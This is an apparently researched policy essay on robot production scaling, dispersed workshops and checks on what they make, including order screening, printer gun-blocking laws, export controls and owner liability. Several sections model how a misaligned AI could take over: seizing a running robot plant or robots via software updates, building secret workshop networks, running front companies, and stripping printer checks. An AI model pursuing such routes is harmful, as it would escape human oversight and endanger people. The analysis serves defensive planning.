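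The first stage is AI-directed human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches them and tells each one how to work better. Forethought expects physical output to rise about tenfold. It estimates that the advice would make the average worker about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better planning would triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Office workers whose jobs AI has taken would move into manual work, doubling the manual workforce. Together these would multiply output by twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten.

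The first two factors probably overlap, since a firm may be unusually productive partly because its workers are unusually good. It may also have better machines, which other firms cannot get through advice. If the first two factors together tripled output instead of multiplying it by six, the total gain would be sixfold.

This stage would especially help small workshops. Germany's dispersed aircraft plants ran short of experienced managers and inspectors, and an AI could advise a two-person shop as easily as a large factory.

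People can only work so fast, so further growth needs machines that replace them. The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories, where AI-controlled robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. Forethought measures the speed of this stage by the robot doubling time, which is how long robots and factories take to double their own stock. It tentatively estimates about a year for the first doubling. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

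The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that robots could at best double their numbers in days or weeks.

Nobody knows how to build such machines, and the comparison with animals is weak evidence about whether anyone could. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might design these machines without first building ordinary robots, while Lee suspects that this would take decades. If the AI succeeded, one small laboratory could contain a complete production system, so counting workshops would be pointless. The AI would still need people or existing equipment to make the first machine.

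### Two estimates of the first doubling

Forethought calculates the first doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control the machines.

| | From the value of factories | From what a robot earns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $5.4 trillion of capital, $2.6 trillion of output a year | $100,000 robot, $240,000 of work a year |
| Simple result | About 2 years | About 5 months |
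| Reasons it could be longer | Complex factories often take more than a year to build | New factories cost more than rented space, and building them quickly costs more still |
| Reasons it could be shorter | Machines run day and night, and AI makes them 2 to 4 times as productive | AI replaces paid planning and engineering |
| Forethought's result | About 1 year or less | About 1 year or less |

The first method estimates how long factories take to produce their own value. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year, all of it new machinery, takes one year. Forethought applies this method to all American manufacturing in 2022.

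The page gives both totals in billions instead of trillions, but the error affects both equally and doesn't change the ratio. According to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official statistics, manufacturers had $5,464 billion of fixed assets in 2022. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing, also from official data, gives $2,684 billion of output. Fixed assets were therefore equal to 2.04 years of output, and the 2023 figures give 2.00. Forethought's summary also prints the division upside down, but its calculation is the right way round.

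Simple division leaves out compounding and wear. If each new machine starts work at once, the stock grows by about 49 percent a year, continuously compounded, and doubles in 1.4 years (0.693 / 0.49). If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, growth would fall to 39 percent and the doubling time would be about 1.8 years. The two corrections roughly cancel, so two years is a reasonable starting point.

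A bigger problem is that much of manufacturing doesn't make machines. In 2023, producers of durable goods such as machinery, cars and electronics held just under half of the capital in CEIC's figures. Most of the rest belonged to makers of chemicals, food, fuel and similar products. Robots also need mines and power stations, which don't count as manufacturing.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. The calculation used government tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half of what it made, output would double every 20 months.

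The start would be slower, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for building more are scarce. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four years. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The tables describe what industries buy today, so they can't show whether robots will be able to do the jobs.

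Forethought's other method calculates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the price of another robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive as the average worker, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 pays for itself in five months.

But a robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because that cost is spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots has to double in one year, their work in that year must cover the cost of a whole new factory, which makes this part of the cost ten times as high. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then roughly halves it because AI would do the planning and engineering that people now do.

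Binder's payback time is only six weeks, mostly because the robot is cheaper. It costs $30,000 and replaces workers paid $30 an hour around the clock. Those wages come to about $263,000 a year, close to Forethought's figure. Unitree, a Chinese company, already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

Payback time is a weaker guide than the factory calculation, and Forethought gives it less weight. It depends on what employers would pay for a robot's work, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs. The money a robot earns also can't buy another robot if no spare motors are available to build it.

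Both estimates also depend on robots lasting long enough. Lee considers reliability and repair costs a major obstacle for humanoids. If a robot needs a year to make another robot and breaks beyond repair after a year, the number of robots never grows.

### From 10,000 robots to a million

Growing from 10,000 robots to a million, a 100-fold increase, takes about 6.6 doublings.

How long this takes depends on whether robots get easier to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles, based on how costs have fallen in other industries. The table uses three doublings, the figure for the whole economy.

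| First doubling takes | Doubling time never changes | Doubling time halves after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 2 years | 13.3 years | 9.3 years |

Ordinary industry could probably build a robot workforce sooner than scattered workshops could. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months. They doubt this pace is a reliable trend, because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. But if demand surged at the end of 2027, for instance because robots had become able to do most manual work, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, with people still running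 the factories.

An AI that wanted a million robots would therefore do better to let people build them than to start with 10,000 and have those secretly build the rest. People would also have good reasons to build them.

### Why workshops cannot copy themselves

Production closure is the share of a production system's parts and machines that the system can make itself. A fully closed system would need only raw materials and energy from outside.

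RepRap, a 3D printer project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, shows how much of itself a small machine can make. In 2008 a RepRap printed the plastic parts for another printer of the same design, which were roughly half of its parts, not counting nuts and bolts. A person had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the machine. RepRap's builders call the bought parts "vitamins", after the substances a living body needs but cannot make.

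As with Ukraine's drones, a higher percentage would not have made the printer much more independent as long as its builders still had to buy the motors.

Forethought also thinks that individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves. It expects a large group of factories to achieve closure together, with some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on AI and manufacturing, explains why such factories would contain few humanoids. If a product needs 1,000 separate motions, a chain of 1,000 simple devices, each doing one motion, can replace 1,000 general-purpose robots. The essay illustrates this with devices that each cost a hundredth as much as a robot and work ten times as fast, so the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money. Such a chain makes sense only for very large numbers of identical parts, so a small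 workshop would buy the parts from a plant that had one.

The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are reducers, the precise gears between a motor and a joint that trade speed for force. Denain and Rivière calculate that each humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. In the earlier example, the last doubling, from 500,000 robots to a million, would use a full year of the world's output.

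A network building 10,000 humanoids a year would need about 2 percent of the world's supply of both types. Its camera purchases would be much less noticeable, since the world makes 7 billion a year. The motors need magnets, which come mostly from China, and the robots also need chips, which a workshop cannot make.

The reducer shortage may not last. Manufacturers don't need clean rooms to make reducers, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged. They credit much of this to Chinese industrial clusters, where suppliers and robot makers are close together and can improve designs faster than scattered competitors in Japan. This suggests that dispersal would slow a robot industry. An AI could share lessons between distant workshops instantly, but it would still have to wait for parts to arrive.

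Assembly is easier to scatter. Denain and Rivière estimate that a mature humanoid factory would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, a rate similar to a car plant's. At that rate, a 5,000-square-foot workshop would assemble 450 a year, and 22 such workshops would make about 10,000. But the estimate relies on a production target set by the American company Agility Robotics, whose 70,000-square-foot factory now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. At the factory's current output per square foot, a 5,000-square-foot workshop would make between 11 and 36.

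Small drones are much easier to build in scattered workshops, as Ukraine has shown, and Denain and Rivière think drone output can rise before anyone builds large factories for it. But a small drone cannot splice a cable or change the bearings in a cooling pump. These workshops could therefore give an AI weapons long before they gave it a workforce that could replace people.

### Could an AI hack a factory and make robots there?

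Engineers argue that an AI that broke into a factory's computers could not make the machines build something else, although this happens in a common version of the takeover story. An automated line has grippers, moulds and fixtures that fit one range of products, and people have to change this equipment before the line can make a different product. People also load materials, move work between lines, clear jams and test what comes out. An intruder could stop a car plant or spoil its cars, but could not make it produce robots.

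The objection holds for today's factories. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles, even though it owned the building and wanted the change. An AI that tried this without the owner's consent would have to hide months of deliveries and construction.

AI could speed up such changes in several ways. It could guide workers through unfamiliar tasks, as in Forethought's first stage, so the plant would need fewer specialists. Industrial robot arms have long been strong and precise, but engineers had to program every movement in advance, which was very expensive. Binder argues that AI able to see and plan would remove most of that work. *Toward deep automation* puts more weight on AI that designs the production machines, since computer-controlled machine tools can already make one-off parts for them with little labour.

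All of these save time on design, programming and training, but they do much less to shorten the wait for a large casting or the months needed to install and test equipment. Lee adds that much of what workers know about a machine is not in any manual. If everyone in the chip industry vanished, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. A car plant is probably easier than a chip factory in this respect, so the objection will weaken for robots before it weakens for chips.

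Factories can change products quickly when their owners cooperate. During the Second World War, American car plants switched to military vehicles, and annual growth in tank output rose from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold. An AI might therefore gain more from influencing the people who decide what a factory makes than from hacking its machines.

Binder argues that production could grow greatly even if some jobs resist automation. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. That is a good answer to an economist who doubts that growth could be so fast, but an AI that wanted to be free of people would still depend on workers who could refuse to do the last task.

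### Many small sites or a few giant plants

Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, each making 500,000. Matching that output would take about 22,000 workshops of 5,000 square feet, even if they used their space as efficiently as the plants did.

Governments could easily watch 20 plants. Each would employ thousands of people and be too large to hide, and building one takes six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. The danger is that an AI might take control of a plant that was already running. In a month, that plant would make about 42,000 robots, roughly as many as 90 of the workshops would make in a year. Suppliers could stop deliveries once they knew, but the AI could still use the parts in stock.

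Scattered sites would be harder to inspect, but a secret network would grow slowly. If it began with 100 robots and doubled every year, it would have 10,000 after 6.6 years. By then ordinary factories might be making millions of robots a year. Secrecy would get easier as robots replaced workers. The 39 hidden rifle workshops in the earlier example had 195 workers, any of whom could go to the police. If robots did the work, the police would have to rely on suppliers, neighbours and electricity bills.

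A few thousand robots could not sustain a growing AI civilisation, which Cotra thinks would take millions. They might keep one data centre and its power supply running for a few years, until the chips wore out. This is the most serious way a hidden network could help an AI, because people could no longer stop the AI by refusing to work. People could still cut the data centre's power lines or attack the building.

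Giant plants seem the greater danger overall, mainly because they can make more robots faster. An AI that controlled one could build a large robot force before anyone had time to respond, while a network of scattered workshops would take years to build a much smaller one. Giant plants are also more likely to exist, because they make robots more cheaply.

A misaligned AI might gain more by taking over robots that people have already bought than by building its own. Manufacturers can often update the software of machines they have sold, and the faults in 3D printer makers' cloud services showed how many machines one company can reach. If a million robots took updates from one company, an AI that broke into its systems might gain control of them all in a day, wherever they were built. A million robots from 20 manufacturers with separate software would be much harder to seize at once.

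## Which production to spread, and how to check what it makes

A government would worry more about giant robot plants than about scattered workshops, but new workshops still add some risk. Before paying for them, it would have to weigh that risk against the protection they give and decide how to check what they make.

### Weighing protection against misuse

Invented numbers can illustrate the comparison. Suppose a crippling attack has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year and would do 100 units of harm to a country. Local capacity that prevents 30 percent of that harm would save 0.3 units a year on average. Suppose the same capacity also makes it slightly easier for an AI's collaborators to have weapons made, and that successful misuse would do 1,000 units of harm. If the yearly chance of misuse rises by 0.03 percentage points, or about one additional catastrophe in 3,300 years, the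 expected harm rises by 0.3 units a year and cancels the gain.

More generally, let *p* be the yearly chance of an attack, *L* the loss, *s* the share of the loss that local capacity avoids, *M* the cost of misuse and *d* the yearly chance of misuse that the capacity adds. Leaving aside building costs, the capacity does more good than harm if

*psL* > *dM*

The break-even value of *d* is *psL*/*M*, and it moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

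| Change to the invented numbers | Added yearly chance of misuse that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 percentage points |
| An attack has a 0.1% yearly chance | 0.003 |
| An attack has a 5% yearly chance | 0.15 |
| Local capacity avoids only 10% of the loss | 0.01 |
| An attack costs 1,000, the same as misuse | 0.3 |

An AI could already place orders with thousands of firms, so what counts is how much the new firms add to the chance of misuse. In the earlier example, where an AI asks one firm after another, going from a hundred firms to a thousand raised its chance of success by less than 0.2 percentage points. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that an AI tries this, the extra firms add less than 0.002 percentage points to the yearly chance of misuse, far below the break-even. Spreading a rare capability from ten firms to a hundred would add about 0.45 points to the yearly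 chance, 15 times the break-even.

Nobody knows *p* or *d*, because no AI has crippled a country or had a weapon made for its own purposes, and both chances will change as AI improves. They are probably linked, since an AI able to cripple a country would also be good at finding people to work for it. If both chances doubled, the answer would stay the same, because it depends on the ratio of *d* to *p*. With the first set of numbers, the capacity is worth having whenever *d* is less than 3 percent of *p*.

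An error of 0.01 percentage points in *d* changes the result by 0.1 units, while the same error in *p* changes it by 0.003. Governments also have more influence over *d* than over *p*, because they can choose which production to support and how to check it. For equipment that is nearly useless to an attacker, *d* is close to zero, and *p* determines only how much money is worth spending on it.

Part of the benefit does not depend on AI. If an ordinary shortage causes a loss of 2 units, happens one year in ten, and would be half as bad with local capacity, that capacity adds 0.1 units a year to the benefit. Planners have past cases to draw on for this part, such as the flooding of the factory that made most of America's hospital fluids.

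### Sorting production by what else it could make

| Capacity | What it protects | Use to an attacker | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain stores, seed and mixed farming | Food | Almost none | Fuel, fertiliser |
| Water treatment | Drinking water | Little | Pumps, power, disinfectant |
| Filling and packing medicines | Patients on common drugs | Little | Active ingredients |
| Printing plastic spare parts | Equipment already in use | Some gun parts and drone frames | Filament, design files |
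| General machining with electronics | Almost any machine | Weapons, drones, parts for robots | Motors, chips, bearings |
| Explosives and propellants | Armed defence, mining | Direct | Chemicals that many governments control |

The first three rows are the easy cases. A water works that makes its own disinfectant from salt and electricity needs fewer deliveries, and it is safer because it no longer has to store tanks of chlorine gas that could leak.

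Medicines are harder to classify because the equipment ranges from very specific to very general. A line that fills saline bags can do little else. Buterin hopes for locally made open-source vaccines, which would protect far more people than a second filling line. But equipment that turns a genetic sequence into a biological product is general-purpose, so it needs controls on which sequences people can order.

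The last two rows are most dangerous together. A shop with lathes can make a pump shaft, and a shop with an electronics bench can repair the pump's controller. Someone who has both, along with explosives, can make guided weapons. Armed groups have usually made the easy parts and bought the others, so it matters that the other parts stay hard to buy. A programme can support machine shops and electronics repair in many towns without putting explosives in any of them.

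### Would single-purpose capacity be enough?

People who lose everything at once die first from a lack of water, food, warmth and medicine, and dedicated equipment can supply most of that. It is also faster than general-purpose equipment. In the Covid example, one moulding machine overtook a farm of 500 printers within twelve days. Ending the American shortages of infant formula and hospital fluids required another plant for each, and a general workshop could have made neither product.

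The case against relying on single-purpose plants is that an attacker can target whatever the planners left out. A government might duplicate its water works and drug plants, then lose its large transformers or a valve nobody had considered. Single-purpose plants also break down, and a water works with a cracked impeller, the rotating part that drives the water, needs a new casting or a machinist. And a country under attack may need to fight, as Ukraine has, which requires the manufacturing capacity that is easiest to misuse.

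Suppose, again with invented numbers, that single-purpose capacity avoids 20 percent of the loss and that adding general workshops raises this to 30 percent. The general workshops then add a benefit of only 0.1 units a year, which a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of misuse would cancel. If they also keep the dedicated plants running, they provide a larger share of the protection, and that share grows as the emergency goes on. Stocks and dedicated plants would provide most of the protection in the first month, but after a year without imports, nearly everything still working would depend on people who could make parts.

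Most countries already have general machine shops, though. Keeping those open, with tested design files and a stock of bearings and motors, adds much less risk than building new ones and may give most of the benefit. Single-purpose capacity is therefore the better first use of public money. It probably gives most of the protection that general-purpose capacity would in a short crisis, but not in a long one.

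### Checking customers and orders

Before cutting any metal, a contract manufacturer can check the customer's name against sanctions lists, ask what the part is for and look at the drawing. The US Commerce Department gives exporters a list of warning signs, such as a customer who will not explain what a product is for or whose business has no use for it. Such checks matter because, in the earlier example, an AI's chances depended more on the rate at which firms reported suspicious orders than on the number of firms.

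False alarms are the main drawback of screening orders. Suppose a manufacturing website takes a million orders a year, ten of them for weapons, and its software flags 90 percent of the weapons orders but also 1 percent of the legitimate ones. Staff would have to review about 10,000 orders to find nine for weapons. At 15 minutes each, this takes 2,500 hours, which a large firm can manage. A two-person shop with 500 orders a year would spend little more than an hour on its five false alarms, but it would almost certainly never see a real one, and its owners might stop taking the alarms seriously.

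The check fails when the customer gives a plausible false explanation. The British steel firms that made the barrel for Iraq's supergun had paperwork describing the parts as petrochemical pipes. The check also fails when a buyer divides the work among several firms, because each firm sees only a part that looks harmless. Firms could catch divided orders by pooling their records, but a shared database of who makes what would help an attacker choose targets.

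An AI could run dozens of plausible front companies at once, keeping the emails and accounts of each consistent, which few human smugglers could do. If a manufacturer used an AI to review its orders, the reviewer might be another copy of the model that placed them. A person should therefore decide on the orders that software flags and check a random sample of the ones it passes.

Companies that make DNA to order have tried this kind of screening for longer. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check each customer and compare the ordered sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms. An expert reviews any close match. This worked well enough to become normal practice among the large companies, but it was voluntary at first, so a buyer could look for a company that didn't take part.

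Tests have found gaps even among companies that screen. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of the corresponding genes. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

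Machine parts would be harder to screen than DNA. What a gene does depends on its sequence, so a company can keep a list of dangerous sequences, whereas the same steel tube might go into a bicycle or a gun. Machining also has thousands of small firms, which makes it harder to agree on a standard and easier to avoid one. The DNA companies' experience is more useful for organising the checks, especially the practice of testing them with disguised orders.

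### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

Several American states have tried to build the check into the machine. In 2026, New York and California passed laws meant to stop 3D printers from making guns, while a similar bill failed in Washington State. Neither law affects printers on sale today.

| State | Measure | Status in December 2026 | When sellers might have to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Blocking technology in printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | Signed in May 2026 | About 2029, unless a working group finds it infeasible |
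| California | Blocking technology in printers (AB 2047) | Signed on 26 September 2026 | Only after an industry standard appears |
| Washington | Blocking technology in printers (HB 2321) | Died on 12 March 2026 | No date |
| Washington | Rules on making guns with printers or digital code (HB 2320) | Signed on 24 March 2026 | Does not require blocking |

Software would compare each design with a library of gun parts before printing starts and reject any that are too similar. Lieb (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, quotes an employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software and would benefit from a law requiring such checks, who says the method is mature and ready for this use.

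In New York, a working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards. Officials then have nine months to write rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), if the working group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to issue rules until the group changes its mind. The law also lets the state build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with printer makers and software developers. That library would need protecting, although many of the files are probably already online.

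Licensed gunsmiths can get permission to buy printers without the technology. Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), a court can make gun-industry firms pay $5,000 for each unlawful sale, and the attorney general can go to court to stop other sellers.

In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill in February with the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety. Her office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (2026) presents data from twenty cities as evidence of a growing threat. The final version of the bill depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. Once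 ASTM publishes one, the department has two years to issue guidance, and the sales ban follows a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking. A standard published just before that deadline would lead to a ban by mid-2032.

Stevenson (2026), who runs a 3D printing news site, writes in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that reliable detection is impossible, so ASTM will never publish a standard and the law will have no effect. Stevenson may be right about the outcome, but ASTM might instead publish a standard for imperfect detection and leave the state to decide whether it is good enough.

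Washington's failed bill was much stricter. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) would have required blocking that even a user "with significant technical skill" could not defeat, starting in July 2027 (BillTrack50, 2026). The state instead enacted a measure on gun-making and digital gun files, listed in Washington Governor's Office's *Bill actions*.

Critics expect blocking to miss guns and to stop harmless objects. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association supports the New York and California measures but "it's not going to work", because criminals will change their designs or print elsewhere. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says pipes and S-shaped wall hooks can look like gun parts. Copiers can easily recognise a banknote because it has one exact design, but EFF notes that many shapes can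 do the few simple mechanical jobs in a gun. If the world's three million printers each ran 100 jobs a year, wrongly blocking one job in a thousand would stop 300,000 prints a year.

New York's 3D printing rules would burden some people more than others. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) predicts that small manufacturers could not afford to develop detection software, and that hobbyists' open-source printers might become unusable in the state. EFF's *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) adds that manufacturers could use the rules to lock in customers and collect their data. New York dropped a plan to allow only face-to-face sales, which would have made printers much harder to get in rural areas, where people may need them most for repairs.

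A printer that has to send every file to a company's server for checking is the worst option for a workshop that is supposed to survive an attack, because it would create the same dependence as the printer makers' cloud services. A check that runs inside the printer avoids this, but its library of designs goes out of date. Either way, an AI able to alter a printer's firmware could remove the check, and an AI able to design a part could probably design one that the software does not recognise. The technology might stop a teenager with a downloaded file, which is a reasonable aim for a gun law, but it would do almost nothing to reduce the risk from a misaligned AI.

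Marking printed objects might help investigators more. *Secure Information Embedding in Forensic 3D Fingerprinting* (2024) describes a way to build a code into an object that investigators can read even if the object is broken and missing pieces. Marking doesn't block any prints, so it causes no false alarms and works without the internet. But someone who controls the printing software can try to remove the code, so the system also has to protect the printing process. The threat of tracing would not deter an AI, but it might deter the people printing for one.

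### Export controls and scarce inputs

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods abroad. Forty-two countries coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and many also require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are for a weapon. The controls work best on equipment that few companies make, such as the advanced metal printers the United States added to its list in 2024.

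Export controls delay or refuse sales to honest buyers, which can be a serious problem for a poor country trying to build its own workshops. They also fail when goods travel through a third country, as most of the Chinese drone parts in Ukraine do, and they do not apply to a part that never crosses a border.

Controls on materials still work inside a country. European Union rules bar shops from selling the general public certain chemicals that can be made into explosives, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. As a result, shop staff need training, and some hobbyists and small businesses have to find substitutes. Thieves, corrupt insiders and buyers who stocked up earlier can get around such rules. Governments also lose interest when nothing happens. The United States let its main programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapse in 2023.

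A scarce input that everyone needs is a poor choice for this kind of control. Restricting motors or circuit boards would hurt the workshops that repair pumps at least as much as anyone making drones, and it would create a new chokepoint. Explosives are the best candidate because no water works, bakery or drug plant needs them. Of all these checks, controlling explosives takes the least away from local manufacturing. It also covers workshops that nobody has found, since they too must get explosives from somewhere. It does little against weapons that don't use explosives, or against an AI that wants robots for labour.

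### Making owners pay

In 2025, Buterin proposed making owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over. He wants liability to fall on someone who both influences the risk and can pay. He thinks making an AI's users liable gives the best incentives, but users may be too poor to cover a catastrophe. Owners are more likely to have the money, and making them liable would push people everywhere to secure their systems. He also likes that the rule is general, because a law written around today's AI models can soon be out of date.

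The proposal suits data centres and large laboratories better than workshops. Suppose a workshop has $500,000 in assets, and each year there is a one in 10,000 risk that an AI uses its machines in a catastrophe costing $1 billion. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. But the owners can lose only the $500,000, so their own expected loss is $50 a year, and they would not spend $5,000 on better security to avoid it. Compulsory insurance would fix the incentive, but a premium covering the full $100,000 a year would put the workshop out of business.

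Production would then move to large companies that can afford the premium, which is the opposite of what Buterin wants. A milder rule could excuse owners who met a basic security standard, such as keeping machines offline and logging their jobs. Buterin warns against putting liability everywhere, and accepts that it would not restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster. Courts are also slow, and might not survive a large enough catastrophe.

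### The debate over decentralised defence

Buterin's proposals reflect a general distrust of safety plans that depend on a trusted centre, because he thinks the centre is often the source of the danger. He gives the example of Covid, which he says government-funded virus research may have caused, and he blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He also argues that where attack is easy, somebody eventually takes power by offering protection. These are also reasons not to let a few owners control all the factories a country needs, including its robot plants.

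He lists three ways an AI could take over, by hacking computers, releasing an engineered plague or manipulating people, and matches each with a kind of defence. But he leaves out an AI that gets weapons or robots built, which is where local workshops might do harm.

Buterin says the most compelling objection to his original essay came from people who expect advanced AI soon. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences, so governments also have to slow the dangerous technology down. He would start with liability and, if that were not enough, would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies approve each week, for either every chip or none. He describes both measures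 as stopgaps, since a job that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. He wants people to use the time to build defences.

Short timelines are a strong objection to building new plants but a weak one to stockpiling and other preparation. The American magnet factory agreed in 2025 is due to open in 2028, and a new drug plant also takes years to build and approve. A government that expected trouble within two years could fill warehouses, approve foreign suppliers and test printed spare parts, but it could barely finish a factory. A pause of a year or two would help most if the government had already ordered the machines.

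Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar priority from a different starting point. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. On their view, there is more time to build it, and doing so is worthwhile even if nobody ever faces a superintelligent attacker. Resilience covers hospitals, software and public institutions as well as factories, so their argument doesn't show that workshops are the best use of the next dollar.

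The scientist Michael Nielsen likes much of Buterin's vision but doubts that it is sufficient. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he observes that most technologies are dual-use to some degree, so sorting them into offensive and defensive will be very hard. He also asks who would pay, since markets undersupply safety. The makers of Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. The vincristine figures show the same problem on a small scale, since a second supplier was affordable but not profitable.

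Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make for anyone who knew how. If none exist, Nielsen finds Buterin's approach very sensible. If some do, the only sensible policy may be never to discover them. This is the worst case for local manufacturing, because every ordinary workshop would be dangerous and inspectors could not visit them all. Leaving a recipe undiscovered also protects less against an AI than against people, since an AI that is good at science might find it itself. But thousands of workshops already exist, so a few more would hardly change that danger.

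Other people would rather have a few closely monitored plants. The usual model is nuclear enrichment, which takes place at a small number of sites that international inspectors can visit, measure and film. Buterin would reply that the inspectors need oversight too, and that an AI that deceived a single inspectorate, or took over its cameras, could hide activity at every plant at once. A country with only one monitored plant could also lose it to a flood.

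The two sides disagree less than they seem to about products that need only a few backups. In the pump example, most of the gain in reliability came from the second site and nearly all the rest from the third. Three explosives plants in different regions, each with its own inspectors, would give a country most of the protection against accidents that three hundred would, and officials could still visit all three every week. The two sides would disagree most about an attacker who could hit three sites on the same night. Having more sites does help against that attacker, but hundreds of sites are easier to accept for water treatment than for explosives.
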